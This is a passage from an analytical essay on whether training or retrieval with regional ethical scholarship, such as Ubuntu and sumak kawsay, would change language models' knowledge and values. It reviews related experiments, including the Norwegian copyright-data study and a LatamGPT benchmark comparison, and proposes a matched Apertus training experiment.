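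### Would scholarship have the same effect?

Scholarly articles would change a model's values less than the compassion documents did, even in much larger quantities. Those documents had only about 5 million tokens, but they repeated one message and linked it to how an AI assistant behaves. A billion tokens of African philosophy would contain many messages, with objections to most of them, and hardly any would concern AI assistants. Ordinary post-training also consists largely of general requests, and training on such requests did the most damage in Seawell and colleagues' experiment.

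Articles also mostly describe a way of reasoning, but a model may need to see it applied. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the later examples. Mid-training increased the largest model's rate of following those two rules from 19% to 53%, but the gain was smaller when the mid-training texts described the rules without showing anyone following them. By analogy, an article on Ubuntu and personhood might change a model's advice less than a transcript in which an elder helps a family decide who will care for a grandmother.

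Such transcripts would also help answer the objection that people don't live by scholarship. A philosopher in Durban may defend a theory of personhood that few of her neighbours have heard of. They may rely instead on church teaching, family custom and practical concerns such as the price of a flight home. Adding her articles to a corpus would improve a model's account of her theory, but the articles would be poor evidence of what people in Durban value. A developer who wanted to know that would need interviews, local journalism or surveys.

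Disagreement within a tradition creates a different difficulty, because the most efficient ways to teach a model, repetition and brief summaries, favour the views that appear most often in a collection. Gudynas and his allies dominate the citations on *sumak kawsay*, so a larger collection could strengthen their account unless its makers deliberately gave space to the culturalists and eco-Marxists. The model that rewrites the texts could also add its own bias. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave three language models identical instructions for writing compassion documents, the models trained on those documents scored 46.7%, 38.4% and 37.3%.

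A model can also learn a view without endorsing it, and the charter experiment suggests that even endorsement may not affect its decisions. But endorsement is not necessarily the goal. A chatbot that could explain Confucian views of filial duty, including feminist criticism of them, would be useful to many people, but it would be presumptuous to urge those duties on every user with a Chinese name. It would be more reasonable for a model to raise considerations from a tradition when they are relevant to a user's problem and let the user weigh them.

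### Could models look the scholarship up instead?

Retrieval means finding text relevant to a user's question and giving it to the model along with the question. *Local Knowledge at a Price*, a blog post about the Latin American model LatamGPT, argues that regional data may be more valuable for retrieval than for training, because any model can then use it without retraining. With retrieval, a model can also cite its source, and a journal can correct or withdraw an article.

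Giving a model a relevant article works well for direct questions, as the tests with Wikipedia articles showed. Someone who asked what eco-Marxists think of *buen vivir* would probably get a better answer from a model given the right article with the question than from one trained on that article.

A model may not use the moral ideas it is given. Lee and colleagues gave three small models descriptions of 37 moral theories and other principles, and had each model pick the relevant ones before judging a dilemma. Average scores across three tests rose by 0.8 points for one model and fell by 0.5 and 3.5 points for the other two. In one example, a model chose ten principles but mentioned only two. After extra training on their own successful answers, all three models beat their original scores by 0.6 to 4.2 points. Larger models would probably make better use of the descriptions, but the result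 suggests that retrieval and training work best together.

Retrieval also depends on someone deciding to search. The user in Durban who asks about a job abroad doesn't mention Ubuntu, so an assistant has no obvious reason to look it up. A developer could make the assistant search for local traditions whenever a question concerns family, but the user may be Hindu, secular or uninterested in Ubuntu. And if the assistant searches a bibliographic database, it won't find the scholarship missing from that database.

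### The closest existing experiments

The best matched experiment comes from Norway. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, with and without copyrighted books and newspapers, most of them from the national library (*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, 2024). Every model trained for the same number of steps. The model trained with the copyrighted material scored 6.7% higher on average across Norwegian tasks such as reading comprehension, translation and general knowledge.

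Further training on newspapers raised the weaker model's scores by 6.4% and nonfiction books raised them by 3.2%, but fiction lowered them by 1.4%. When the researchers started from Mistral, a model already trained mostly on English, the books and newspapers made very little difference. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, also narrowed the gap between the models trained from scratch.

This is good evidence that library material can improve a model, though the benefit may be small for developers who start with a capable one. The tests didn't cover ethical traditions, and the larger corpus also contained more text in other languages. Each model trained from scratch took about 50,000 processor-hours.

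LatamGPT is closer to this subject. Its developers continued training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on about 230 billion words of regional text. The text includes court decisions from Buenos Aires, Peruvian library records and Colombian textbooks, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* compares LatamGPT with Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B.

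| Test in Spanish | LatamGPT | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American culture, 104,847 questions | 39.5% | 37.6% |
| Latin American culture, 500 questions reviewed by people | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| General academic knowledge and reasoning | 45.8% | 61.5% |
| School mathematics | 78.8% | 88.8% |

The small regional gain and large general loss may not come from the regional text, because the two models also had different post-training and LatamGPT's developers haven't released the version from before post-training. The cultural questions cover subjects such as food, wildlife and public figures, so a model could do well on them without knowing any political philosophy. Nobody tested the model's values in this comparison.

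### A matched experiment

A better experiment could start with Apertus, a multilingual model whose makers have published its training data. Olmo 3 would be a poor choice because it was trained on little Spanish or Portuguese text. Researchers would train four versions of Apertus, each on the same 9 billion tokens of web text plus 1 billion tokens that differed between versions.

| Version | The other billion tokens | What it helps to show |
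|---|---|---|
| Plain | More web text | What extra training does by itself |
| Regional scholarship | Latin American articles, books and theses on ethics and politics | The effect of the missing work |
| Indexed scholarship | Work on the same subjects from journals in Web of Science | Whether any philosophy would do as well |
| Regional everyday text | Interviews, local news, sermons and advice columns | Whether scholarship or ordinary writing changes values more |

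The last three collections should have the same mix of languages. Otherwise, a gain could come from more practice in Spanish. The researchers would run each version three times, with the data in a different order each time, to see how much results vary by chance. At Olmo 3's rates, twelve runs of a 70-billion-parameter model would cost roughly $90,000 before post-training. Each version would then get two kinds of post-training, one ordinary and one that includes example answers applying regional ideas to everyday problems.

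To test knowledge, specialists would ask each version of the model about authors, disputes and objections, in Spanish, Portuguese and English, and grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Some questions should concern debates deliberately left out of the collection. If scores rose as much on those questions as on the others, the model would have become better at philosophy questions in general without learning much from the particular texts.

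To test unprompted use, researchers would ask the models for advice on problems such as whether a town should accept a mine that would pay for its school, without naming any tradition. Graders would look for relevant considerations, such as obligations to a river, and give no credit for merely mentioning the phrase *sumak kawsay*.

To measure the values that models express, the researchers would ask them survey questions that people in the region had also answered, then compare the two sets of answers. They should compare the models' answers with scholars' views separately, since those views may differ from everyone else's.

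The researchers would also repeat general tests of mathematics, coding and reading to measure whether, and how much, the new text weakened those abilities. If regional scholarship improved knowledge but changed advice only with the second kind of post-training, developers who wanted different advice would need new example answers as well as more articles. If models trained on indexed scholarship did just as well on every test, the missing journals would matter less than their absence from the databases suggests.

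A 10% share is about 80 times what the collection would get in Olmo 3's pretraining, even if it were repeated seven times. A positive result would therefore have to be confirmed by a second run at a realistic share. A failure at 10% would be more informative, because a smaller share would be unlikely to do better.
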